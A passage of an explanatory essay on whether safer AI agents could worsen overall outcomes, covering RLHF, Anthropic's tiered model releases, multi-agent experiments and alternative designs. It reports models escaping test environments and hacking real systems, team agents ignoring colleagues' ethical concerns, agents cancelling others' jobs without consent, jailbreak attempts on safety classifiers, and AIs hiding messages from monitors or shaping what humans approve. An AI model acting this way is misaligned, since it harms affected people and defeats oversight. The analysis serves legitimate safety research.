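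If others would have developed RLHF anyway, as Christiano claims, that limits both the harm and the good his work could have done. One critic concluded that the work was at best neutral. Christiano objected that doing something sooner matters a lot, because researchers can then move on to harder problems. That is reasonable, but having RLHF sooner also lets companies release products sooner. Both the good and the harm depend on how much longer RLHF would have taken without his work.

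Christiano also doubted that a delay would have helped much, because without RLHF people would have underestimated AI for longer and then invested more suddenly once they realised their mistake. He expected most useful safety work to happen when researchers have systems that are close to being dangerous, so he saw less value in extra time before then.

RLHF could also have made hidden problems harder to notice. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* quotes a critic who says the method teaches a model to do whatever makes people press the "approve" button, even if that means deceiving them. Christiano accepts that some bad behaviour looks fine to the people rating it. He replies that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF, and that companies would otherwise have covered up most of the same problems with cruder fixes.

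The example of RLHF therefore supports Critch's claim that companies quickly put alignment research into products. It doesn't show that RLHF had a large effect on the pace of AI, since even Habryka's estimate was only a few months.

### One model with two levels of access

More recent decisions give better evidence about whether companies wait for safeguards. In April 2026, Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to a small group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software. The model was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws, which would also have made it useful to attackers. Anthropic said it hoped to offer similar capabilities to all its users once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse. By June, Anthropic judged that it had such safeguards and released Claude Fable 5 to the public.

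The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for requests related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or attempts to copy the model's abilities. When they flag one, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, which happens in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) quotes an Anthropic manager describing the safeguards as "deliberately more conservative" at launch, so the weaker model would also handle some legitimate scientific and security work.

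Approved organisations can use Claude Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports that the restricted programme had grown to about 200 organisations, from about 50 before June. Anthropic has kept the two levels of access in later versions. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable has strong safeguards against misuse, "which allows us to make it available to all users".

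This is unusually good evidence that safeguards can widen a release. Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so a difference in raw ability can't explain why only one is public. Anthropic also announced its condition in April, before meeting it, so the condition is less likely to be a reason chosen after the release because it sounded good.

Better filters, rather than a better-behaved model, allowed a public release. Anthropic's automated tests found about as much misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 as in Opus 4.8. The safeguards increased use, but so did the lower price, as Fable 5 cost less than half as much as Mythos Preview.

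Whether the public release increased the risk of misuse depends on what would have happened without it. If Anthropic would have kept the model restricted, the release gave attackers who previously had no authorised access a chance to get around the filters. If Anthropic or a rival would soon have released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Fable's filters probably reduced the risk. In both cases, people who gained access for ordinary work benefited.

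Anthropic later had to suspend access to both models, even though they met its own standard. Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, attributes the suspension to government directives. Anthropic then made the models available again.

In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced that the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). The company had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring and controls.

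If that account is accurate, a researcher who improves the classifiers will bring the next release forward. Dai expects leaders to behave this way when they can see a problem. It also fits the slowdown that Amodei had called for in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). If capabilities have to wait for risk prevention, faster progress on risk prevention lets capabilities advance faster too. This need not make AI more dangerous, as long as the people setting the pace take account of the problems that matter most, but Dai worries that they will only take account of the ones they can see.

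### Releases that went ahead anyway

Anthropic launched Fable 5 without waiting for perfect safeguards. Outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours looking for a "universal jailbreak", a general technique for getting around the safeguards, without finding one. But the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Anthropic wrote that universal jailbreaks were probably impossible to prevent completely, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch attackers before they used them at scale.

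A company can therefore treat a visible problem as solved when the remaining risk seems acceptable, and it has some freedom to decide what is acceptable. Customers may influence that decision. Anthropic expected Fable 5's cautious filters to frustrate some users. Three months later, its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) described steps to address customers' feedback on safeguards.

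Some known problems have not stopped releases for long. Johnson reports that during the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped from internal test environments, and some hacked into real systems while trying to complete a task. Anthropic still publicly released new versions of Fable in September and November. It may have fixed the faults behind its own incidents first, or decided that the remaining risk was acceptable.

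A company that releases a model despite a known problem may still have delayed the release or restricted access because of it. A release soon after a safety advance doesn't prove that the advance caused it, because the model may only just have been ready or a competitor may have been about to launch. Estimating the effect of safety work requires knowing what the company would have done without it. Anthropic's April statement comes closest to showing this, because the company said in advance what it was waiting for, but it is still the company's own account.

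The invented case used a single number for the chance that a company would delay a release. Real decisions suggest that this chance depends on the problem, even within one company. Anthropic held back a model that could help strangers carry out cyberattacks, but accepted some risk that attackers would eventually get past its filters. Dai's argument therefore applies most strongly to safety work on problems serious enough to stop a release, and hardly at all to work on problems that companies already tolerate.

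### Do safety standards slow only the careful labs?

A 2026 post on the EA Forum also doubts that technical safety research achieves much on its own, but it predicts the opposite effect on careful labs. When researchers show that more safeguards are necessary, careful labs adopt them and slow down, while reckless labs ignore them. The reckless labs attract more investment and use their better models to build the next ones. Eventually, the most advanced AI is controlled by more reckless labs than it would have been without the research.

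Dai expects safety research to let a careful lab release sooner, whereas according to the EA Forum post, it would slow that lab down. Both can be right because they concern different kinds of research results. A careful lab has more to do before release when research reveals a danger, and less when it provides a good safeguard. Both effects occurred at Anthropic in 2026, when concern about cyberattacks kept Mythos Preview restricted in April and better classifiers allowed the public release in June.

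The post describes the claim that caution slows labs down as perhaps the weakest part of the argument, but there is now some evidence for that claim. In November, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

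Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, whereas the post's argument implies they should have fallen. This is weak evidence, because share prices move for many reasons, and there were rumours that weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in breaking encryption.

The post also assumes that reckless labs won't adopt voluntary standards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that good practices spread through competition, which he calls a "Race to the Top". He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, standards spread more evenly than the post assumes. But he doesn't name the practices or the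 companies, and a company may become interested in a practice without adopting it.

Amodei also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example leads other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate", so he doesn't think the improvement in safety is worth the extra speed. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still spread good practices.

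The EA Forum post recommends spending more on policy work, so that governments require every lab to meet the same standards. Labs would then no longer fall behind by being careful, and fines would make recklessness less profitable. But this would not by itself solve the problem Dai raises, because policymakers can only write rules about dangers they recognise, and Dai expects them to miss many of the same problems that company leaders do.

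## Is there a safer design that better agents could displace?

Safer agents can entrench a worse system only if a better one is possible. In the invented town, the better system was a transit network. For AI, whether there is a better system depends partly on how dangerous a system of many agents would be. Developers mostly train and test agents one at a time, but companies increasingly use them in groups, where the agents divide work or act for different people. If a group of well-behaved agents also behaves well, there is less need for a different design.

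### Teams of aligned agents

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to teams built from the same model. In ten, the AI wrote a consulting proposal for a client who could profit by harming people. The researchers based these on cases US federal agencies had brought against companies, including one over discriminatory lending. The other two were software tasks, one to recommend news articles when false stories attracted the most views, and one to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treatment was expensive.

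Teams built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 served the business goals better than single agents, but scored lower on ethics. An AI grader judged the proposals' ethics by the published principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. For the software, the ethics score depended on how many false articles the program recommended or how many sepsis cases it missed. The table shows how far the teams' ethics scores fell below those of single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

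| Task | Gap with Claude Opus 4.1 | Gap with Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting proposals | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| News recommendations | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Single agents refused more of the consulting jobs than teams did, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. But more than three-quarters of the gap in ethics scores for proposals remained when the researchers excluded refusals. Human raters who didn't know which proposals came from teams also scored the teams' proposals as less ethical, at an average of 0.38 compared with 0.72 for single agents.

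The newer model nearly closed the gap on two kinds of task, which suggests that better alignment of each agent can help a team. On the news task, single agents and teams both became more careful by the same amount, so the gap did not change. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with OpenAI's models, though GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when working alone.

Dividing the work seems to have caused much of the problem. Agents with a broad role in a proposal raised ethical concerns, while agents that only searched the web or projected finances did not. Some agents ignored emails from colleagues who raised concerns, then stopped writing to them. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and approve the work.

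In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes in more detail, using teams of one project manager and eight programmers. In their sepsis task, 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The agents had to write a program that caught at least 95 per cent of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Even a program that treated only the minimum of 27 patients, all with sepsis, would have averaged $1,445, so the agents could not meet both goals.

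With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the teams' programs missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than single agents' programs did, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 or less for two weaker models. But on a news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

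In principle, a team has more chances to notice a problem. Suppose a single agent has a 90 per cent chance of testing the finished program. A team of nine would match that if each member had an independent 23 per cent chance of testing it. If each had only a 10 per cent chance, the team's chance would fall to 61 per cent. In the sepsis experiment, teams tested the whole program less often than single agents, found harm less often and were less likely to try to fix what they found. These differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap, but for less of the gap on the news task.

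Srinivasan and colleagues tried group chats, several kinds of peer review, and telling every agent it was responsible for safety. None of these reliably closed the gap. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work, and to make one agent responsible for the whole program's safety, with authority to change any part of it. Even this left a gap of 8 points on the news task with Opus 4.6.

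### One agent for each person

Teams in these experiments shared a goal, but agents may also act for people who want different things. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent serving everyone with a group of agents that each served one person. It used 77 scenarios in which people shared something scarce, such as a clinic's appointments.

In one set, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single agent built on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64 per cent of the best possible result. Separate agents achieved 30 per cent if they could message each other and 7 per cent if they couldn't. As groups grew, more agents did nothing. Some models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without consent, about four to seven times per run, although Opus 5 never did. The group usually got more valuable work done in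 runs with such interference, so a good result did not mean that the agents had treated everyone properly.

Simple rules sometimes helped a lot. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents had to find urgent patients an appointment and rebook anyone they displaced. Separate agents succeeded 71 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for the single agent. The separate agents' success rate rose to 95 per cent after the researchers told them not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call.

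In another set of scenarios, agents placed group orders for meals or booked trips. The agent that completed an order often had not read a message containing someone's request. Paliskara and colleagues reran cases in which Opus 5 agents had failed to honour the request. The agents honoured it 46 per cent of the time when nothing was changed, and 73 per cent of the time when the software blocked checkout until they had read their messages.

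Most of these scenarios tested how well the agents served people, and few involved danger. A single agent for everyone isn't clearly a safer design. It would need access to everyone's information, a single fault could affect them all, and people with competing interests might not trust it.

The order in which agents speak can matter too. In *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (Bajaj, Singh and colleagues, 2026), four agents playing a regulator, a data scientist, a risk manager and a consumer advocate took turns judging invented loan applications. With a small model, the approval rate ranged from 67 per cent to over 95 per cent depending only on the order of the agents. For larger models, the paper gives the range as 14 percentage points in one place and at least 21 in another, so the size of that effect is uncertain.

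Having the agents vote separately removed the effect of order, but a small model acting as judge approved about 98 per cent of applicants, including 95 per cent of those with poor credit. A larger model approved 75 per cent of those with poor credit and 90 per cent of those with good credit. Model size mattered here, although Bajaj and colleagues argue that safety depends on how agents interact and not on the size of the model. Their evidence supports the narrower claim that testing agents separately is not enough.

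### Would perfect alignment solve this?

None of these studies began with perfectly aligned agents. Even agents working alone wrote some unethical proposals, and agents placing group orders sometimes made unfounded claims about people. Working in groups may have exposed flaws that each agent already had. If so, better alignment could remove much of the danger, as it did on two kinds of task when Shen and colleagues switched to a newer model.

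But developers want some of the behaviour that caused trouble. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that staying within an assigned task can be sensible, because an agent that takes arbitrary initiative can also do harm. A programmer's agent that rewrites a colleague's code might prevent a disaster or cause one. Alignment training can't settle whether the agent should make such a change unless someone has decided who is responsible for the whole system.

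The answer also depends on what alignment means. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) warns against inferring misalignment from a bad outcome. If every harmful result counted as misalignment, aligned agents would be safe by definition, and no experiment could show otherwise. Großmann would define the alignment target in advance, for example as doing what the user intends.

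By that standard, aligned agents can produce results that nobody wants. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which restaurant-booking agents reserve extra tables to give their users more choice. Each agent serves its own user well, but restaurants respond by overbooking, and tables sit empty in restaurants that are fully booked.

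Capable agents may fail to solve such problems by negotiating, even when all their users would gain from an agreement. The separate agents sharing a computing budget could talk to each other, yet they achieved less than half as much as the single agent. They did better with a leader, and each person still kept their own agent. Teams with a leader outperformed the single agent in groups of four and eight when they were told to rank jobs by value.

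### Could people lose influence while every agent behaves?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that companies and governments need people as workers, customers and taxpayers, which gives people influence over them. As AI takes over more work and decisions, that need weakens. For example, a government that gets most of its money from taxing AI companies has less reason to listen to its citizens.

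Kulveit and colleagues expect people's losses of economic, political and cultural influence to reinforce each other until they can't be reversed. This could happen without any AI disobeying anyone. For example, a company's board might check the decisions of an AI manager. If rivals move faster without such checks, the board may tell the AI to stop asking for approval, even though every board might prefer to keep the checks if the others did too. Better alignment could speed this up, because boards would be more willing to hand decisions to an AI they trusted.

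*Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that people may first lose ground to teams of humans and AI assistants. If the AI shapes the team's values, and the team outcompetes people working alone, important work could drift away from human values while humans still appear to be doing it.

Critics doubt that people would let this happen. An AI aligned with a company's shareholders should still spend the profits as they wish, and voters could elect politicians who promise to change course. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that gradual scenarios assume AI will keep advancing without people challenging it. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that such scenarios are ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. It also argues that handing decisions to aligned AI could be good, since humans are often selfish and incompetent,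 and suggests that people could deal with problems as they emerge.

The last suggestion works only if people still have enough power when they notice the problem. The point about shareholders also does little for people who own no shares. But the critics are right that the argument needs to explain in more detail why voters and owners wouldn't act while they still could. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI, much as a patient can choose a treatment without directing the surgeon's hands. So handing over a task isn't enough to show that people have lost influence.

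### An AI that predicts but doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, started the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build an AI with no goals of its own. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) compares this "Scientist AI" to a scientist who tries to understand the world and report honestly on it, whereas an agent tries to change the world.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how it would work. Software first converts texts into statements about who claimed what, so the AI can learn that a company called its drug safe without accepting that the drug is safe. Training then teaches the AI to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given all the evidence. The training never rewards the AI for what happens after people read its answers, so it gives the AI no direct reason to manipulate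 them.

Separate code then decides whether to release an answer or carry out an action. It asks the AI how likely a particular harm is with and without the release, and converts each probability *p* into log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). It blocks the release if

**Log-odds of harm if released − log-odds of harm if withheld > *α***

where *α* is a limit that the developers choose. If releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the difference is about 2.3. The code would block the answer if *α* were 2, but release it if *α* were 3.

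This check fails if the AI understates the danger. Bengio and colleagues argue that a disaster would require it to do so in a coordinated way across many answers, and that training is very unlikely to produce such a pattern by accident. If a disaster required 20 misleading answers, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all 20 would be 1 in 100 billion billion. But if one flaw could distort all 20, the chance could be as high as one in ten. Their proof therefore depends on the assumption that coordinated errors are rare and that training doesn't favour them. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse or mistakes caused by missing data.

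It also doesn't cover every system that someone might build around the predictor, and turning the predictor into an agent may be easy. A program could list possible actions, ask the predictor which is most likely to achieve a goal, carry out that action and repeat. In LawZero's design, such actions must pass the safety check, but a user with a copy of the predictor might leave the check out. LawZero is itself researching agentic extensions.

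An AI that only answers questions can also gain power over events if people stop questioning its advice. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) argues that a safety test at launch is inadequate because each answer can do more harm as the user's trust in the system grows. Honest predictions would reduce the danger of manipulation, but users could still follow mistaken ones.

LawZero has not yet built the whole system. Bengio and colleagues set out requirements for the software that converts texts but don't provide a finished algorithm. LawZero also proposes experiments to test the assumptions behind the proof. LawZero (2026) announced in July that it will train and evaluate core components on computing resources donated by NVIDIA. Critics worry that the system will arrive too late to matter, because leading models are improving quickly and matching them is expensive.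 Many customers want an AI that completes tasks, so even an excellent predictor might not replace agents.

### Many narrow services

In 2019, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that people could get the benefits of advanced AI from a large collection of services instead of a single general-purpose agent. Each service would do a narrow task, such as translating a document or designing a part, with limited time and resources. Some services could help engineers develop new ones. People would decide which services to combine and for what purpose.

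Narrow AI services are already common, so this design has a longer record than Scientist AI. But nobody has shown that a collection of narrow services can replace general agents for most work. Someone has to plan the job, choose the services and fix problems between them. Customers may want an AI to do that too, and that AI would be an agent.

Narrow services have another weakness. In the team experiments, the agents with narrow jobs were the ones that failed to raise ethical concerns during the consulting tasks. A service that calculates loan prices might work perfectly and still help a bank discriminate, because it doesn't have access to the whole plan. Srinivasan and colleagues also cite research by Jones and others in which attackers combined individually safe models to do harmful tasks that neither model could reliably do alone. Someone therefore still has to be responsible for the whole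 system, even when each service is limited in what it can do.

### Agents that leave important decisions to people

The most widely used of these alternatives is probably to let an agent do routine work but require a person to approve anything consequential. Critics of fully autonomous agents favour keeping some human control of this kind, and programming agents that ask permission already work this way.

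Requiring human approval has a mixed record. Claude Code's users approve nearly every permission request but are much more willing to reject a plan, so people may pay more attention when an agent asks them about a few important choices.

Human approval can also lose its value over many years. Trivedi and colleagues imagine radiologists who train with AI from the start and never learn to find what it misses. In this scenario, more experienced radiologists lose some of their skill through lack of practice. The AI then learns from the doctors' approvals, which increasingly repeat its own suggestions.

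*The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that people could keep formal authority but lose real influence even with a single AI, no competition and a goal of promoting human welfare. Such an AI might do better by its own measure if it shaped what people approved of so that they didn't overrule it. A veto is therefore a weak safeguard unless people can get independent information and have time to use it. Meeting those conditions makes approval slower and more expensive, which gives companies a reason to weaken it.

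### Institutions for agents

People who can't fully trust each other rely on courts, contracts and inspectors. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes something similar for AI agents. Its "governance graph" specifies who can act, what others can observe, which actions are penalized, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. Software would apply these rules while the agents run. This is meant to make following the rules an agent's best option, even if training has left it with the wrong goals.

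Suppose two pricing agents could each gain 10 by secretly agreeing to charge more. If monitors have a 20 per cent chance of catching them, a fine of more than 50 makes honesty the better choice. If the agents learn to hide their messages and the chance of being caught falls to 5 per cent, the fine must exceed 200. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that agents can hide messages in ordinary-looking text. Fines also work only on an agent that cares about losing what the fine takes away.

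Pierucci and colleagues describe their paper as theoretical. A companion paper applies the idea to collusion among agents in a Cournot market, an economic model in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce. There are no results yet from a large system with many owners. But some remedies that worked in the team experiments are small institutions, including the safety lead and the rule that blocked checkout until an agent had read its messages. Both are easier to introduce where one company runs the whole system. Paliskara and colleagues warn that a leader may not be available when different people's agents meet in a shared workspace.

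### Do safer agents take money from the alternatives?

LawZero's funding has grown as agents have improved, whereas it might have shrunk if safer agents were drawing investment away from the alternatives. *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research* (Hemmadi, 2025) reported that LawZero had US$30 million at its launch and over US$35 million by August 2025. In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to C$300 million. *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (Soltys, 2026) reported that the money will help pay for a Berlin office and a computing partnership in Canada.

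This is evidence against a strong crowding-out effect but not a weaker one, since funding might have grown even faster if agents had been more dangerous. LawZero presents its work as a response to AI systems that deceive people or resist shutdown, so governments may have funded an alternative because agents still weren't safe enough. They would have less reason to do so if agents became reliable. The new commitment is only about a thousandth of Habryka's lower figure for one year's investment in AI.

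Work on agents and work on the alternatives can also support each other. LawZero calls Scientist AI an "ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing" other companies' systems. If it works in that role, it will become part of the agents it might have replaced. That would make agents safer, but it could also help entrench them by giving companies less reason to move away from them.

Better agents can also make a safer design work better. An agent assigned to lead on safety in a team of agents is useful only if it will pursue safety. Human approval works better when an agent describes its plans honestly, and institutions have less to police when most agents follow the rules. Pierucci and colleagues present their proposal as an addition to existing alignment training. Better agents therefore do more to support these designs than to displace them.

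### The alternatives are less proven than transit

The comparison with transit is weakest here. The invented town's council shelved a plan for a kind of system that many cities already run. Governments have counted deaths on buses and trains for decades, so the council could estimate how many lives a network would save. Nobody can make such an estimate for a full-scale Scientist AI or an economy of agents governed by shared institutions. Human approval has a longer record, but the evidence from programming agents gives little reason to treat it as a proven safe alternative.

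This uncertainty makes safer agents less likely to do net harm by displacing an alternative. In the town, a safer car that ended any chance of new transit did net harm only if the council had been more than 72 per cent likely to build the transit. That calculation assumed the transit would work. If it had only an even chance of working, and a failed network left travel unchanged, the safer car could not do net harm even if the council had been certain to build the network.

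A much better alternative would change this result. Suppose today's agents do 100 units of harm, safer agents would do 70, and an alternative would do 5 if it worked. Safer agents that ended all work on the alternative would do net harm if the alternative would otherwise have had more than a 32 per cent chance of being adopted and working. Someone who thinks agents could cause a catastrophe might therefore worry about losing even an unproven design, but they would need some evidence that it would work and that people would have adopted it.

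## How can alignment work be judged by its effect on the whole system?

Whether a safer agent does net harm depends on how much people use it, what they would have used instead, and how likely they were to switch to something better. Developers learn much of what they know about an agent by testing its underlying model, but those tests don't measure any of these factors. They also only partly show how often the agent will do harm, because that depends on what the agent can access and who checks its work as well.

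### Why testing the model isn't enough

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, treats safety as a property of a whole system, including the people who run it. *Unsafe at any AUC* applies her approach to AI and points out that accidents can happen even when no component has failed. Boeing, for example, argued to regulators that a subsystem it was adding to the 737 MAX-8 had already performed well in a military tanker. But the MAX-8 version differed in important ways, the pilots did not know about the differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

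Leveson's method for finding such dangers in advance is called STPA, short for System-Theoretic Process Analysis. Suppose a company wants an AI agent to maintain its database of customers' orders. The analysis would have four steps:

1. Analysts list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. One loss would be the permanent disappearance of customers' orders. One hazard would be an agent that can delete records with no recent backup.
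2. They map who or what controls each part of the system, and what information comes back. Managers set the agent's permissions, a programmer approves its commands, and the agent changes the database. Logs and error messages tell the programmer what happened.
3. They look for unsafe control actions. An action can be unsafe because someone takes it, fails to take it, takes it at the wrong time, or stops too soon or too late. The programmer might approve a deletion in the live database, or the agent might delete old records before the backup has finished.
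4. They work out how each unsafe action could come about. The programmer might think the command applies to a test copy, because both databases have the same name.

All of these dangers can arise even with an aligned agent. The analysts can also ask what people will do once the agent has a good record. After a year without an incident, managers might stop paying for hourly backups or let the agent delete records without approval. STPA can reveal how making an agent safer might lead people to weaken the protections around it. It does not estimate how likely this is, or how many more tasks people will hand over to the agent.

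Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, make a related argument about misuse. A phishing email may contain only an urgent deadline and a request to open an attachment. The harmful part is the attachment, which the model that wrote the email has no access to. To reliably refuse phishing emails, the model would have to refuse to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences outside the model, such as scanners for incoming mail and lists of dangerous websites.

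The Collective Intelligence Project compares a model to a bank teller who follows every rule and still helps a fraudster. Banks expect this to happen sometimes, so they also have transaction limits and audits.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that some content is harmful whatever people do with it, and say their argument applies less strongly to accidents than to misuse. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it. That seems right, especially for agents. An agent that hides its mistakes undermines the logs that the programmer needs to control it.

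Engineers already assess self-driving cars for particular roads, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) contrasts this with work on general-purpose models, which typically covers dangers that don't depend on a specific use, such as a model's ability to evade human control. An agent that runs a company's database needs both kinds of assessment.

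### Counting harm and estimating change

Even a complete record of the harm an agent does would not show whether making it safer was a good idea. Environmental researchers deal with this problem in life-cycle assessment, which estimates a product's effects from raw materials to disposal. An attributional assessment estimates the product's share of the world's pollution, while a consequential assessment estimates how total pollution would change if people made more or less of the product.

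The two can give very different results. Suppose a country gets half its electricity from dams that emit almost nothing and half from gas plants that emit 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. The average is 200 grams, so an attributional assessment assigns 200 grams to each kilowatt-hour a heater uses. But if the dams are already running at full capacity, the gas plants must supply any extra electricity, so switching on another heater adds 400 grams per kilowatt-hour.

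For an AI agent, an attributional assessment would count the incidents the agent caused, which helps decide who should pay for the damage. A consequential assessment would compare all incidents, including those caused by people and other systems, with and without the agent. An agent that causes 8 incidents a month might have replaced employees who caused 12, or it might have been deployed instead of a system that would have caused 2.

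Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommend assessing the "marginal risk" of releasing a model, which is the risk it adds beyond that from existing models and other technology. They and others judged that openly available models added little risk from the automated discovery of security flaws, but a substantial risk of sexual images made without consent. Such judgments can go out of date quickly. Two years later, Claude Mythos Preview proved skilled at finding security flaws.

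### A safeguard that increases expected incidents

Suppose an agent does 1 million tasks a month and causes 10 incidents. A safeguard would cut the rate to 4 incidents per million tasks, but people would then use the agent twice as much, so it would cause 8 incidents a month. If people adopted a rival design instead, it would do the original 1 million tasks with 2 incidents.

| Situation | Tasks a month (millions) | Incidents per million tasks | Incidents a month |
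|---|---|---|---|
| Today's agent | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| With the safeguard, same use | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| With the safeguard, double the use | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Rival design | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The safeguard should have prevented 6 incidents a month but prevents only 2, so the rebound is 67 per cent. There is no backfire, because there are still fewer incidents with the safeguard (8 a month) than without it (10 a month).

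Now let *p* be the chance that people adopt the rival if the agent stays as it is, and *q* the chance if it gets the safeguard. Then

**Expected incidents without the safeguard = 10 − 8*p***

**Expected incidents with the safeguard = 8 − 6*q***

If the safeguard lowers the rival's chance from 50 to 20 per cent, expected incidents rise from 6 to 6.8 a month. The safeguard breaks even if *q*, the rival's chance with the safeguard in place, is one third, and it reduces expected incidents if *q* is higher. If the rival's chance was below 25 per cent to begin with, the safeguard cannot increase expected incidents, even if it cuts that chance to zero.

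The harm in this case requires both extra use and the loss of the rival. If use had stayed at 1 million tasks, the safeguard would have left at most 4 expected incidents, even if the rival had no chance. If use had doubled but the rival had kept its 50 per cent chance, there would have been 5 expected incidents.

The extra tasks are also worth something. With the safeguard, people can expect the agent or its rival to do 1.8 million tasks a month instead of 1 million. The extra 0.8 million tasks come with 0.8 more incidents, a lower rate than even the rival's. That is probably a good trade if an incident means a lost afternoon, but it may not be if an incident means a death and the victims aren't the people who benefit from the tasks.

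Timing matters too. Suppose nobody can adopt the rival for three years. Until then, the safeguard prevents 2 incidents a month, or 72 in total. After that, it adds an expected 0.8 a month, so it does net harm only if people stay locked in for more than seven and a half years after the rival becomes available.

### Which of these numbers can anyone measure?

Some of the figures in this example could come from ordinary company records, while others would be little better than guesses.

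| Figure | Where it could come from | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Current use | The company's logs | Few |
| Current incidents | Logs, complaints and investigations | Some incidents go unnoticed |
| Incident rate with the safeguard | A trial with randomly chosen customers | Serious incidents may be too rare |
| Extra use caused by the safeguard | The same trial | Use may keep growing after the trial |
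| Incident rate of the rival | Small pilots | The rival may work differently at scale |
| The rival's chance of adoption, with and without the safeguard | Forecasts | Only one of the two situations will happen |

A company could give the safeguard to a random half of its customers. After six months, the half without it would have done 3 million tasks and had about 30 incidents, and the half with it would have done 6 million tasks and had about 24. The incident rates, 10 per million tasks and 4 per million, differ by far too much for chance to explain. So do the numbers of tasks, and that difference shows most of the rebound. But chance could easily explain the difference between 30 and 24 incidents. At this pace, it would take about three years to be reasonably confident that total incidents had fallen.

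Companies already release products in stages, which gives them a chance to make this kind of comparison. But comparing the organisations that had early access to Mythos Preview with later public users would not show what Anthropic's safeguards did, because the two groups do different work. Randomly choosing who gets a safeguard within each group would be more informative, though a company might reasonably refuse to withhold a safeguard against a serious danger.

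Even a randomised trial would miss the effect on the rival, because customers in both halves of the trial belong to the same market. If the safeguard discourages investors from funding the rival, neither half can adopt the rival. Forecasters could estimate the rival's chance with and without the safeguard, but nobody could check both estimates. The break-even figure makes the forecasters' task easier, because they only need to judge whether the rival's chance would be above one third, not whether it would be 20 or 25 per cent.

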